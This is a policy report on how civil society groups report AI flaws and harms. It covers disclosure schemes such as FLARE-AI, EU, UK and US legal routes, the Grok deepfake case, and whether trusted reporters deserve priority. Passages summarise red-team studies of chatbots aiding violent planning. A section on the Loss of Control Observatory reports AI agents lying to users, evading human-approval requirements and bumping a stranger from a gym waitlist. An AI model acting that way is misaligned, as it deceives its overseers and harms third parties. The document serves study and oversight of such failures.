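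People who complain are not a random sample. Cattell and colleagues warn that a report of bias may rest on biased evidence, and that a developer may reject a valid report on statistical grounds that nobody else can verify. Dai and colleagues identify a similar problem with relying on social media. Posts about sycophancy spread because it affected nearly everyone and produced funny or shocking screenshots. A fault that affects a small group may never get that attention.

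When a model talks with a person in crisis, one case can be enough to support a report. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6693* links a news article to two incidents, the death of a 16-year-old who had allegedly received guidance on suicide from ChatGPT and large-scale mental health crises allegedly associated with the chatbot. The death is a single event with a known victim, but proving the larger pattern would take many more cases.

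A developer should not wait for 149 runs before examining a conversation of the first kind. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that some failures are unacceptable even once. The conversation might also be impossible to repeat, since a tester cannot easily recreate weeks of messages or what the system had stored about the user. The reporting organisation mainly has to show that the conversation is genuine and protect the privacy of the person in it. The failure rate still matters later, when the developer chooses a remedy and checks whether it has worked.

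### From software bugs to a common AI report

Software security has handled reports of weaknesses through coordinated vulnerability disclosure for about 30 years. Whoever finds a weakness tells the vendor privately, gives it time to fix the software, and then publishes the finding. Cattell and colleagues adapted this process for AI in 2024 as coordinated flaw disclosure.

Under this scheme, the developer first publishes a document stating its system's purpose and known limitations. A user who finds a problem submits sample prompts and answers and argues that they contradict the document. The developer checks whether the samples support the claim, then decides whether the problem falls within the stated scope. If it rejects the report, the user can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential data the developer would not show the user. After accepting a report, the developer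 keeps the samples and retests them periodically, because the problem may return in a later version of the model.

The panel is the most important change from ordinary practice, in which someone whose report the vendor rejects can only go public. It would also be the hardest part to establish, because someone would have to appoint and pay the panel, and the developers would have to accept its rulings.

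The DEF CON event tested parts of the scheme. The judges treated each of the participants' 200 reports as a small scientific argument. They returned most reports at the first stage, often because a report showed one example of a known type of failure and no systematic fault. To keep people motivated, the judges introduced $50 payments for interesting single examples alongside $500 for systematic faults. Participants then mass-produced one type of easy example, and the judges stopped paying the $50 for that type the same day.

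The judges repeatedly turned down one security engineer, who learned what they wanted and eventually earned $2,350. McGregor and colleagues think the event would have failed without staff there to talk participants through their submissions. If experienced hackers needed coaching to produce acceptable evidence, a charity reporting a problem, such as a small helpline, is likely to need it too.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by 34 authors, proposed a standard AI flaw report, legal protection for good-faith researchers, and rewards that cover more than security bugs, according to Longpre and Appel's summary. It also called for a Disclosure Coordination Center that would receive reports and pass them to every company and agency concerned. Several of its authors then worked on FLARE-AI, an open-source website that generates a standard flaw report and is meant to deliver it.

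### What FLARE-AI found and what it does

In their survey of 12 reporting systems, Longpre and colleagues found five problems:

- Reporters struggle to find the right channel and to learn what will happen to their report. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports.
- The systems accept different problems and sort them into incompatible categories. Google divided attacks that use prompts into four categories, but its reward programme covered only three.
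- The forms ask for different information. The shortest had seven fields and the longest 53, and most forms asked for the model's name without asking separately for its version or the product in which the user encountered it.
- Recipients seldom pass reports on. Eight systems had some process for coordinating with other organisations, but there was little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors.
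- Reporters get little help with material that is illegal to possess. Only the AI Incident Database's form included guidance on child sexual abuse material.

The researchers examined the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, so some details may have changed. OpenAI, for example, opened its Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026.

FLARE-AI deals with the third problem by requiring only six fields: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact, and the time. Contact details are optional. The full form has up to 30 fields to allow more detail, but the site shows only those relevant to the answers so far.

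The steps for reproducing the fault and any figures on its frequency are optional, so a parent or a helpline worker can file a report from a single conversation. But a report can meet the form's requirements and still leave the developer unable to tell a fault that occurs 2% of the time from a one-off error. An organisation that wants its reports taken seriously would do well to fill in those fields whenever it can safely repeat the test.

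The finished report is a file that both people and software can read. The reporter can download it and send it themselves, or choose recipients from a list of developers, security agencies and incident databases, with the likely ones already selected. In principle, one submission then reaches every chosen recipient.

Delivery of reports has barely begun. When the site launched on 1 July, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described it as a demo that could deliver reports to "a few organizations", without naming them or saying how many were developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but that is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to receive reports.

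One confirmed route for a report is through the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has long connected people who find software weaknesses with the companies affected. According to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the center's experts will review reports that arrive from FLARE-AI and contact the developers where warranted. This route is best suited to security problems, so a charity with evidence of biased answers or a mishandled crisis should probably still write to the developer directly.

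Making reports easier to submit could also make them harder to triage. *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) argues that language models now find software weaknesses about as well as almost any security researcher, so the scarce skill is judging which findings are real. Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, thinks outsiders can't contribute much to that judgement unless the recipient already trusts them. This argument is strong for bugs that a company can find by running a model on its own code, but weaker for a helpline's transcript, because the company can't generate a real person's experience.

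### One flaw in several companies' models

A flaw in one company's model often appears in other companies' models. Longpre and Appel call such flaws transferable. Products built on the same model may also have its flaws. A reporter who tells only one company may leave users of the other affected models and products exposed.

Zhu and colleagues estimate that filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Ideally, the reporter should also repeat the test on each product, because the products' filters may differ.

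Distributing a report widely is also risky if attackers could use the flaw, because each additional recipient might leak it before the repair. Longpre and Appel propose that the Disclosure Coordination Center decide how long to keep sensitive reports confidential. Secrecy matters less for many of the harms that civil society organisations report. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws such as sycophancy, manipulation or harm to users' mental health. Transluce commits to generally warning developers before it publishes a vulnerability, and may alert other companies whose systems could share it. For behavioural flaws it decides case by case, partly because publicity may help people choose safer products without helping attackers.

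### Evidence that is illegal to possess

Reports about child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones, need a separate route. Possessing such an image can be a crime whatever the reason, so someone who saves one as proof may break the law, and attaching it to a report would spread it further.

FLARE-AI therefore asks at the start whether a report involves such material. If it does, the site does not accept the report and directs the person to the appropriate authorities. Child-safety experts consulted by Longpre and colleagues had suggested two parallel reports. One would send the evidence to a specialist body, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. The other, containing no images or prompts, would record only which model was involved and that someone had flagged the risk. Without something like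 the second report, the authorities might deal with the image without the developer ever learning that its model could produce more.

Outsiders also cannot measure how often this fault occurs by repeating the request, since each successful run could create another illegal image. Only a body with legal authority to test for such material could do that safely.

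## Legal routes for outside organisations to raise AI harms

An organisation can send good evidence of a flaw to the developer, but the developer often has no legal duty to fix the flaw or explain why it won't. Some laws give outsiders another route, through a regulator, a court or a right to data. Legislators wrote most of these laws for other purposes, so an organisation's rights often depend on which part of a product caused the harm.

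### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA. Only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing had previously been in that category. PPC Land (2026) reported that OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function, well above the 45 million threshold. That figure has since grown to about 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

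OpenAI has additional duties from January 2027. It must assess the "systemic risks" of its service every year and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on them. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to children, mental well-being, fundamental rights and elections. OpenAI must then take steps to reduce the risks, undergo independent audits and give some researchers access to data. The Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. But none of these duties requires OpenAI to answer a charity that reports a flaw.

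It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because, among other things, it can search the web. According to The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, the DSA should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in an election, but it may not apply to a conversation about whom to vote for. Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, said that risks such as emotional dependency fall outside the law's strongest obligations. The Commission had not yet published the full text of its decision when The Next Web wrote about it in September.

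Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, suggest that the DSA could cover conversations with ChatGPT. Article 34 requires OpenAI to assess risks from its service and from "related systems", which could include the chat function. If the Commission agrees, OpenAI will have to examine how the chatbot affects users' mental well-being, and outside organisations could compare its assessment with the cases they have seen.

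### Whether trusted flaggers have priority with OpenAI

The Commission's designation of ChatGPT as a search engine does not itself require OpenAI to prioritise trusted flaggers' notices. Article 22 of the DSA places that duty on "providers of online platforms". The DSA defines an online platform as a hosting service that stores information and disseminates it to the public at a user's request.

ChatGPT's custom GPTs may still make part of it an online platform. Paying users can build these versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and files, and publish them in a searchable directory that any registered user can browse. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) concludes that these public GPTs meet the definition. Private prompts don't, because nobody else can see them. The paper also excludes conversations shared through a link, because ChatGPT has no public gallery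 where others could find them.

On this reading, an organisation accredited to report scams would get priority for a report about a public GPT built to defraud people, but not for a report that ChatGPT had given a user fraudulent investment advice in an ordinary conversation.

OpenAI's reporting is consistent with a partial platform role. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* refers to Article 24(1), which applies to online platforms, and includes trusted flaggers' notices in its count of notices received. But neither the letter nor OpenAI's help page on the DSA describes a faster queue for trusted flaggers, and the help page directs users to a general form for reporting illegal content.

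The Commission could have avoided some of this uncertainty by designating ChatGPT as a platform. The Next Web argues that this would also have helped OpenAI, because the law partly shields platforms from liability for what their users upload. Calling a chatbot a platform might imply that its answers are other people's content, although the company's own product generates them. Even with a platform designation, trusted flaggers would have had no priority when reporting legal but harmful behaviour, such as a chatbot encouraging a lonely teenager to depend on it.

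### The same image in a private chat and on a platform

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a woman and a chatbot produces a sexualised version without her consent, which stays in the user's private chat. An organisation that learns of the image can report it to the developer, but it isn't clear that the DSA's rules on notices apply to it.

Article 16 entitles a person who reports illegal content to a decision. It applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide. Hacker and colleagues argue that a chatbot's answer fails this test because the model produced it. Lorente and Gardhouse, who cite this argument, accept it for answers but argue that ChatGPT hosts users' prompts, which it stores so that people can return to a conversation. This is awkward for the woman in the photograph, because the original picture, which may be legal, would count as hosted information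 and the sexualised version would not.

In practice, OpenAI accepts reports about ChatGPT conversations through its form without making the reporter settle this question. It checks the reported content against the law and its own terms, and closes the report if the content breaks neither. OpenAI can stop a user from sharing a conversation, disable an existing shared link or, for a serious violation, terminate the user's account. An outside organisation has no right to have its report about the private image read first.

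Suppose the user posts the image on Instagram. Because Instagram is an online platform, reports to Meta from a trusted flagger accredited for this kind of abuse get priority. But removing the post does not stop the chatbot from making another image like it. For that, the organisation has to send a flaw report to the chatbot's developer, and its trusted-flagger status gives that report no priority.

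### The Grok images

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X, which Musk also owns. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could get Grok to alter photos of real people with a short prompt. Grok undressed women and children in the photos and placed children in sexualised positions. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites research by CCDH and puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

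Because X is an online platform, trusted flaggers could claim priority for notices about the images posted there, but not for reports that Grok would generate more of them. This difference was especially hard to justify because the chatbot and the platform had the same owner and the images appeared where users had asked for them. A Commission source told Agence Europe that the Commission would have classified ChatGPT differently if it had been built into a social network, as Grok is.

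In August 2025, the Consumer Federation of America and other organisations asked US authorities to investigate the "spicy" mode of Grok's image and video generator. A separate feature flooded X with altered photos that December, but the groups had warned about the same type of harm.

AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, analysed 50,000 posts on X that mentioned Grok from 25 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. According to Computer Weekly, 53% of the images in the analysis showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those showed people who presented as women.

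Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to respond (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). It opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission opened its own on 26 January. Counting from the last day of AI Forensics' sample, Ofcom took four days to contact X and 11 to open an investigation, while the Commission took 25 days to open its own. These figures measure how soon regulators took their first steps, not how long X took to decide on any report.

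They also don't prove that AI Forensics prompted the regulators to act. Ofcom attributed its investigation to "widespread reports", which included news coverage and complaints from the public. Grok had posted the images openly, so they were easy to find, and anyone with the right tools could count them. If Grok had produced them only in private chats, researchers would have had no posts to collect.

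The investigations have moved much more slowly since. Ofcom was still investigating when it answered a request for information received on 7 January, and had not issued X or xAI with a notice of contravention, according to its *Freedom of Information request*. UK law requires Ofcom to give the company its provisional findings and hear the company's response before making a final decision. It can then impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

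On 11 June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that the deepfakes had violated Canadian privacy law and that the company's changes did not go far enough (Karadeglija, 2026, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*). A day later, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that an investigation had found such images still available on Grok's platform.

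In December, Vergnolle still described the Commission's investigation as a test of whether regulators could enforce the DSA. The law sets no deadline for these proceedings. According to PPC Land, the Commission fined the online marketplace Temu about 19 months after opening proceedings against it.

### Researchers' access to data

Private conversations are the hardest part of a chatbot for outsiders to study, and ChatGPT's designation under the DSA may help. Article 40 of the act, reproduced in Prighter's *Data access and scrutiny*, gives researchers two routes to data from very large platforms and search engines. OpenAI must comply with it from January 2027.

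The first route leads to data that is not public. A researcher applies for "vetted" status for one specific project, and must:

- belong to a research organisation;
- be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work;
- be able to keep the data secure and confidential;
- show that the data is necessary and proportionate for the project;
- commit to publishing the results free of charge.

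The project has to study systemic risks in the EU or how well the company is reducing them. For ChatGPT, Coimisiún na Meán makes the final decision because OpenAI's main EU establishment is in Ireland. A researcher elsewhere may apply through their own country's regulator, which makes an initial assessment and forwards the file.

If Coimisiún na Meán approves the application, it sends OpenAI a reasoned request that sets a date for access. OpenAI has 15 days to ask for changes, but only if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the researcher's needs. The regulator then has 15 days to decide. Trusted flaggers have no such fixed timetable.

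The second route covers data that anyone can see in the service's interface. Researchers at non-profit organisations can use it even if they don't belong to a research organisation, but they must meet the conditions on independence, funding, security and necessity. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* explains that they apply directly to the company. This route is useful for studying public posts on a social network. Most ChatGPT conversations are private, so a charity might use this route to examine public GPTs but not to find out how ChatGPT responds to people in crisis.

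A vetted researcher might be able to investigate how often certain failures occur by asking for OpenAI's own figures. The researcher would have to persuade the regulator that the request protected users' privacy. A small helpline would probably need a university partner to supply the research affiliation and secure computers, while the helpline explained what to look for.

Vermeulen and Lemoine cite AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, as an early user of this route. It is using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI-generated summaries draw readers away from news sites. PPC Land reports that Germany's regulator had received eight applications by the end of 2025, and that the applicants withdrew six of them. The detailed rules had been in force for only about two months by then, so these numbers are weak evidence of how the system will work for ChatGPT.

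Access to data could give an organisation much better evidence for a complaint, but it does not oblige the company to act on what researchers find.

### Complaints under the DSA

Article 53 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), reproduced in Prighter's *Right to lodge a complaint*, lets users complain to the Digital Services Coordinator of the country where they are located. An organisation can complain on a user's behalf. It can also complain in its own name if it uses the service, because the DSA counts legal entities as users.

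The complaint must allege that the company has broken the DSA, not only that a chatbot has hurt someone. CCDH's reports to OpenAI went unanswered, and a real user in Mimi's position could argue that OpenAI had failed to give the decisions that Article 16 requires. Coimisiún na Meán would have to assess the complaint, but it would first face the unresolved question of whether Article 16 covers a chatbot's answers.

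The regulator must hear both sides and keep them informed, but the DSA sets no deadline for assessing a complaint. In its first year, Germany's regulator acted on 1.3% of complaints, according to PPC Land. Some of the others may have been unfounded or belonged with another authority, so the share of valid complaints it acted on may be higher.

Article 86 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Representation*, allows a non-profit to exercise a user's rights under the DSA if its stated aims include ensuring compliance with that law. When the non-profit challenges an online platform's decision for a user through the platform's internal complaints system, the platform must handle the complaint with priority, even if the non-profit is not a trusted flagger.

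This could help an unaccredited organisation that represents a client. If Instagram refused to remove the sexualised image of the woman in the earlier example, she could ask a suitable non-profit to challenge the refusal. However, the priority applies only to online platforms and only after they have made a decision, so it does not help with a flaw report to an AI developer.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems more directly than the DSA does. Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, a public body that checks whether AI systems comply. The complainant does not need to be accredited or to represent a victim. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work and handle it under its own procedures, but Article 85 does not require a decision on each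 complaint or give any organisation priority.

The right to complain has applied since 2 August 2026, but a complaint can only allege a breach of rules already in force. Amendments in 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028. For systems that screen job applicants, the date is normally December 2027. An organisation with statistical evidence that such a system favours men may therefore have to wait until then to allege a breach of those duties, though it could still use discrimination law.

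The amendments also banned AI nudification tools from the first week of December 2026. An organisation that finds a tool that undresses people in photos can now complain that its maker has broken the ban, which was not in force when the Grok images appeared a year earlier.

Article 90 covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and underlie products such as ChatGPT. It allows a scientific panel of independent experts to send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must give reasons and describe the relevant facts. The Commission may then request documents from the developer or evaluate the model, but doesn't have to.

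An outside organisation cannot issue an alert itself, but it can send evidence to the panel's experts and hope they issue one. The Act gives companies that build products on someone else's general-purpose model a specific right to complain to the AI Office about the model's developer. It gives no equivalent right to civil society, including charities that help people harmed by a model.

The panel is also more likely to take up some harms than others. The Next Web notes that official work on systemic risks has focused on nuclear and biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over models and large-scale manipulation. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Politico that the guidance gave more attention to existential risks than to fundamental rights. An organisation worried about teenagers becoming dependent on chatbots might struggle to persuade the panel that this is a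 systemic risk under the Act.

The most forceful route is through the courts. Article 110 of the AI Act added the Act to the laws that consumer bodies can enforce under the EU's Representative Actions Directive. A member state must first recognise the organisation as a qualified entity. To bring cases in other EU countries, the organisation must show that it has worked publicly to protect consumers for at least a year, is non-profit, and is independent of businesses with an interest in the case.

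A qualified entity can ask a court to stop a practice that harms consumers as a group, or seek compensation for them. To get an order stopping the practice, it doesn't have to prove that any particular consumer lost money or that the company was negligent. The court must handle the request "with due expediency". The developer can't ignore such a case as it might an email, but the organisation needs lawyers and money, and the developer must have broken a rule that already applies.

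### Super-complaints and authorised testing in the United Kingdom

To bring a super-complaint to Ofcom, an organisation must show, among other things, that it is independent of the services Ofcom regulates and contributes expertise to public discussion of online safety. A super-complaint normally concerns a problem across several services. The Online Safety Act allows a super-complaint about a single service only if Ofcom considers the complaint particularly important or if the problem affects a particularly large number of people.

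The Grok images would probably have passed that test, but a super-complaint would have been a slow way to report them. Ofcom can take 30 days just to check whether a super-complaint is eligible, whereas it opened its investigation into X a week after first contacting the company. Super-complaints are better suited to a pattern that an organisation has documented over months, such as several chatbots giving children dangerous dieting advice.

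As Parliament passed it in 2023, the Online Safety Act covered services that let users share content with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography, so it did not cover every chatbot. Grok's posts on X were clearly covered, but a companion chatbot that only talks privately with its user and does not search the web might not have been.

In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let it authorise AI developers and child-protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce child sexual abuse imagery. Such imagery is illegal to possess, but authorised testers could lawfully measure how often a model's safeguards fail.

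The proposal gives no priority to reports from these testers, though a developer would find it hard to dismiss results from a specialist body that had tested its model lawfully. The proposal's main weakness is that developers could choose whether to take part. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, urged the government to make the testing compulsory.

### Public reporting in the United States

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to run a channel for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents. An outside organisation can use it without accreditation. Under the law, the office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. It need not reply to public reports or pass them to the developer.

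The law also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The term covers deaths or injuries caused by loss of control over a model, or by someone stealing or tampering with its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape oversight. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A chatbot encouraging one teenager to self-harm would normally not count as a critical safety incident, nor would the images that Grok produced.

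The Take It Down Act of 2025, a US federal law, requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The person depicted can make the request or authorise someone else, such as a victims' charity, to make it. Platforms have had to offer this procedure since May 2026. The same deadline applies to every valid request, so experienced organisations get no priority.

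| Route | Who may use it | Duty to answer | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 16: notice of illegal content | Anyone | Hosting service must confirm receipt and give its decision; unclear for chatbot answers | None |
| DSA, Article 22: trusted flaggers | Organisations accredited in the relevant field | As for Article 16 | Yes, with online platforms; possibly for public GPTs, but not for ordinary ChatGPT conversations |
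| DSA, Article 40: data access | Researchers who meet the conditions | Company must provide the data; for non-public data, it may ask the regulator to amend the request | None |
| DSA, Article 53: complaint to a regulator | Users, or organisations acting for them | Regulator must assess the complaint; no deadline | None |
| DSA, Article 86: challenge to a platform's decision | Non-profits acting for users | Platform must decide on the complaint | Yes, with online platforms |
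| AI Act, Article 85: complaint to an authority | Anyone | Authority must take the complaint into account | None |
| AI Act, Article 90: qualified alert | The scientific panel | Commission may investigate | None for outside organisations |
| AI Act, Article 110: representative action | Qualified consumer bodies | Court must rule on the case | Courts must handle requests to stop a practice with due expediency |
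| UK super-complaint | Eligible organisations | Ofcom usually responds within 90 days | None with companies |
| UK authorised testing, as proposed in 2025 | Developers and bodies that the government authorises | None | None |
| California, SB 53 | Anyone | None; the state may review public reports | None |
| US Take It Down Act | The person depicted, or someone they authorise | Platform must remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request | None; the same deadline applies to everyone |

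## The argument for giving some reporters priority

An organisation with good evidence about an ordinary ChatGPT conversation has no legal right to have its report read first. In 2023, *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*, by Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer, proposed something close to such a right. It argued that the EU should extend the core of the DSA's content moderation rules, including the notice procedure and trusted flaggers, to these models. The DSA dealt mainly with material that users post, so it largely missed material that a model generates. Legislators did not adopt the idea in the AI Act a year later.

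The case for a priority channel depends on five premises:

1. Outside organisations find harms that developers miss.
2. Reports from recognised organisations, whether accredited or partners, are valid more often than reports from the public.
3. Developers cannot promptly review every report.
4. Earlier review leads to an earlier remedy.
5. The gain from priority exceeds the loss to everyone else in the queue.

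Civil society groups have published a good deal of evidence for the first premise. There is much less for the others.

### What outsiders find

In late 2025 CCDH and CNN posed as 13-year-old boys to test 10 popular chatbots on 18 scenarios of planned violence, such as school shootings and political assassinations. The chatbots helped about 75% of the time and discouraged the user 12% of the time, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that Perplexity and Meta AI helped in nearly every exchange. Only Claude reliably discouraged the supposed attackers.

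Gizmodo called the findings eyebrow-raising but limited in scope and statistical rigour. The test produced just over 700 responses, or around 70 for each chatbot. If a chatbot helped in half of 70 independent responses, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate would run from about 38% to 62%. The test can therefore distinguish Perplexity from Claude, but it cannot reliably rank the chatbots in between. It also does not prove that the developers were unaware of the problem, since some may have known about it and accepted it.

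Other groups have looked for harm that develops more slowly. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026) studied how chatbots respond as a user moves from curiosity or grievance towards extremist beliefs. *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* reports that the study ran 180 tests on ten systems and collected 1,800 pairs of prompts and responses, an average of ten exchanges per test. In a conversation about harm that feminism had supposedly done to men, Nomi, a companion chatbot, gradually conceded points and after ten exchanges produced the sentence "I will no longer defend feminism," a change that a single-question test would have missed.

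The Christchurch Call Foundation built its Elevate benchmark for a similar reason. The foundation supports commitments that governments and technology companies made after a terrorist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. Mackenzie Rice, one of its advisers, told Jankowicz for *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (2026) that much of the earlier safety work on terrorism had focused on practical help with attacks, propaganda and weapons. Her team wanted to know how a chatbot affects someone whose motivation is still forming.

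Elevate covers 11 chatbots and two sorts of conversation. In some, a simulated user seeks information, and the chatbot has to recognise when to refuse or hold back part of an answer. In others the user airs a grievance, and the chatbot has to avoid escalating it. Specialists who work with people leaving violent extremism check that the simulated messages are realistic, and the designers compare human judges' scores with those of AI judges, according to Windeler and Rice, in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*

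Elevate supports the first premise because people who have worked with former extremists noticed a gap in what others were testing and had the experience to fill it. A headline failure rate cannot show this. A developer could hire such people, but it would first have to realise that it needed them.

*Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, tried hundreds of prompts on more than 130 AI systems, and about 60% failed. In May and June 2026 the Media Ecosystem Observatory made sustained attempts to get harmful content out of four consumer chatbots and succeeded roughly one time in three. Each group chose its own prompts and pass mark, so the two rates are not comparable.

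The Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs in Britain, collects failures that users have already encountered, whereas all these groups went looking for them. It counts cases with clear evidence of scheming or related behaviour, such as an AI system lying to its user or evading a requirement for human approval. By late summer it had recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), including more than 300 in July, nearly twice as many as in June. In one incident, an AI agent took a stranger off the waiting list for a gym class so that its user could have the place.

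Most of the incidents did no significant harm. The count also depends on posts on X, mostly from software developers describing their own work, so it probably misses many cases. A jump in a single month could reflect worse behaviour, more use of AI agents, or more posting about them.

The Observatory only partly supports the case for a priority channel. Its staff usefully recognise patterns in scattered complaints, but ordinary users found all the incidents. A developer that read only reports from organisations would depend on those organisations to notice what the public had already seen.

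### What outsiders cannot see

Testers can usually examine only conversations that they start themselves, and their results can depend on how they access the model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested two versions of ChatGPT in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, some through the ordinary chat product and some through the programming interface that automated tests normally use. It found large differences between the chat product and the programming interface. An organisation that automates its tests may therefore report a fault that users never meet, or miss one that they do.

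The Tumbler Ridge shooting shows a more serious limit. Months before the attack, the shooter had discussed gun violence with ChatGPT, and OpenAI had banned the account without telling the police. CIVICUS Lens reports that the company now faces 38 lawsuits in a US federal court over that decision. The plaintiffs allege that company leaders overruled some employees who had recommended alerting the Canadian police. OpenAI identified the attacker's second account only after her name became public.

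No test with invented users could have uncovered those conversations. Strangers can see and report a threatening post on a public social network, but they can't see a private conversation with an AI. Paul Ash of the Christchurch Call Foundation makes this comparison in GZERO Media's *How AI is changing violent extremism and radicalization* (2026), warning that private conversations with AI have fewer checks and balances than other platforms. A priority channel could have helped in Tumbler Ridge only if the attacker, or someone close to her, had shown the messages to an organisation that used it.

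The first premise therefore holds for patterns of behaviour that a tester can provoke or callers can report to a helpline, but not for dangers that show up only in the company's own records, and those can be the most urgent.

### Are recognised organisations right more often?

Published accuracy rates for reports are rare, and the best known come from social media. In 2017 Kent Walker, then Google's general counsel, wrote that trusted flaggers' reports to YouTube were accurate over 90% of the time and that many ordinary users' flags were inaccurate. He gave no rate for ordinary users, and Google itself had chosen the trusted flaggers and judged their accuracy.

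The German evaluation by Eifert and colleagues found only a small gap in removal rates, 18% for complaints from expert bodies and 14% for those from individuals. Removal is only a rough proxy for validity, because a platform can reject a good complaint or accept a bad one. Still, these figures do not support the idea that expert reports are several times as reliable as the public's.

Accreditation should select accurate reporters. *More Questions Than Flags* (Jahangir, Vialle and Moses, 2024) points out that applicants for trusted-flagger status have to demonstrate a record of successful flags. But that record is for flagging posts, and learning to recognise illegal hate speech reliably does not teach a charity to estimate how often a chatbot fails. At the DEF CON event, judges sent back most of the reports they received from hackers, who had more relevant training than such a charity. An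 organisation might therefore have to build a new record for reporting on AI.

Experts also disagree about what counts as a valid report. Rice told Jankowicz that Elevate's evaluators differed over where harm begins when a user is only venting, so a chatbot fails a scenario if most of the judges fail it. A developer could side with the minority and reject a report that the foundation considered sound.

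### Whether reviewers are scarce

Jahangir and colleagues wrote that platforms had little incentive to publicise their special channels because they could not vet, prioritise and resolve everything people sent them. Jahangir and colleagues spoke to several organisations that did not know the channels existed. Their explanation of the platforms' incentives is a judgement by people who work in the field, without figures, and it concerns social media in 2024.

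The premise is plausible for AI developers but needs qualification. A developer can have its own models read every report on the day it arrives, so reading need not cause the delay. Someone still has to repeat the test, judge how serious the harm is and choose a change to the system. The number of people doing that work depends partly on the developer's budget. If giving priority to a few well-known charities keeps the worst complaints out of the newspapers, the developer may feel less need to hire more people.

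### From earlier review to earlier remedy

If a flaw report waits 14 days for review and the repair then takes 60, the remedy arrives after 74 days. Giving the report priority might cut the wait to one day and the total to 61. If 1,000 people a day encounter the fault, the earlier repair spares 13,000 of them. But priority makes no difference if the developer holds all such repairs for its next scheduled model release, because the remedy then arrives on the same date either way.

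The premise fails when the company reviews a case and decides not to act. OpenAI's staff examined the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account months before the shooting, and faster review would not have changed the threshold they applied.

Trusted flaggers told Sekwenz and colleagues that platforms act faster on their notices, which is some evidence for the premise in the case of posts. Deleting a post takes seconds once a moderator has decided to do it, so nearly all of the delay comes from waiting in the queue. With a model, much of the delay may come after the decision to act.

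### A made-up queue

Whether giving some reporters priority justifies the disadvantage to others depends on numbers that no developer publishes, but an invented example shows the trade-off. A developer receives 300 reports and has time to review 100. Recognised organisations sent 20 of the 300, and 70% of those are valid. The public sent the other 280, and 10% of those are valid. That makes 14 valid reports from organisations and 28 from the public.

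If the developer picks 100 reports at random, it reviews a third of all the reports and finds 14 valid ones, about nine of them from the public. If it reads the organisations' reports first, it finds all 14 of their valid reports and can still review 80 reports from the public, of which eight are valid. The total rises from 14 to 22, though the developer finds about one fewer valid report from the public.

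In general, the number of extra valid reports that priority finds is

R × (1 − C/N) × (p − q)

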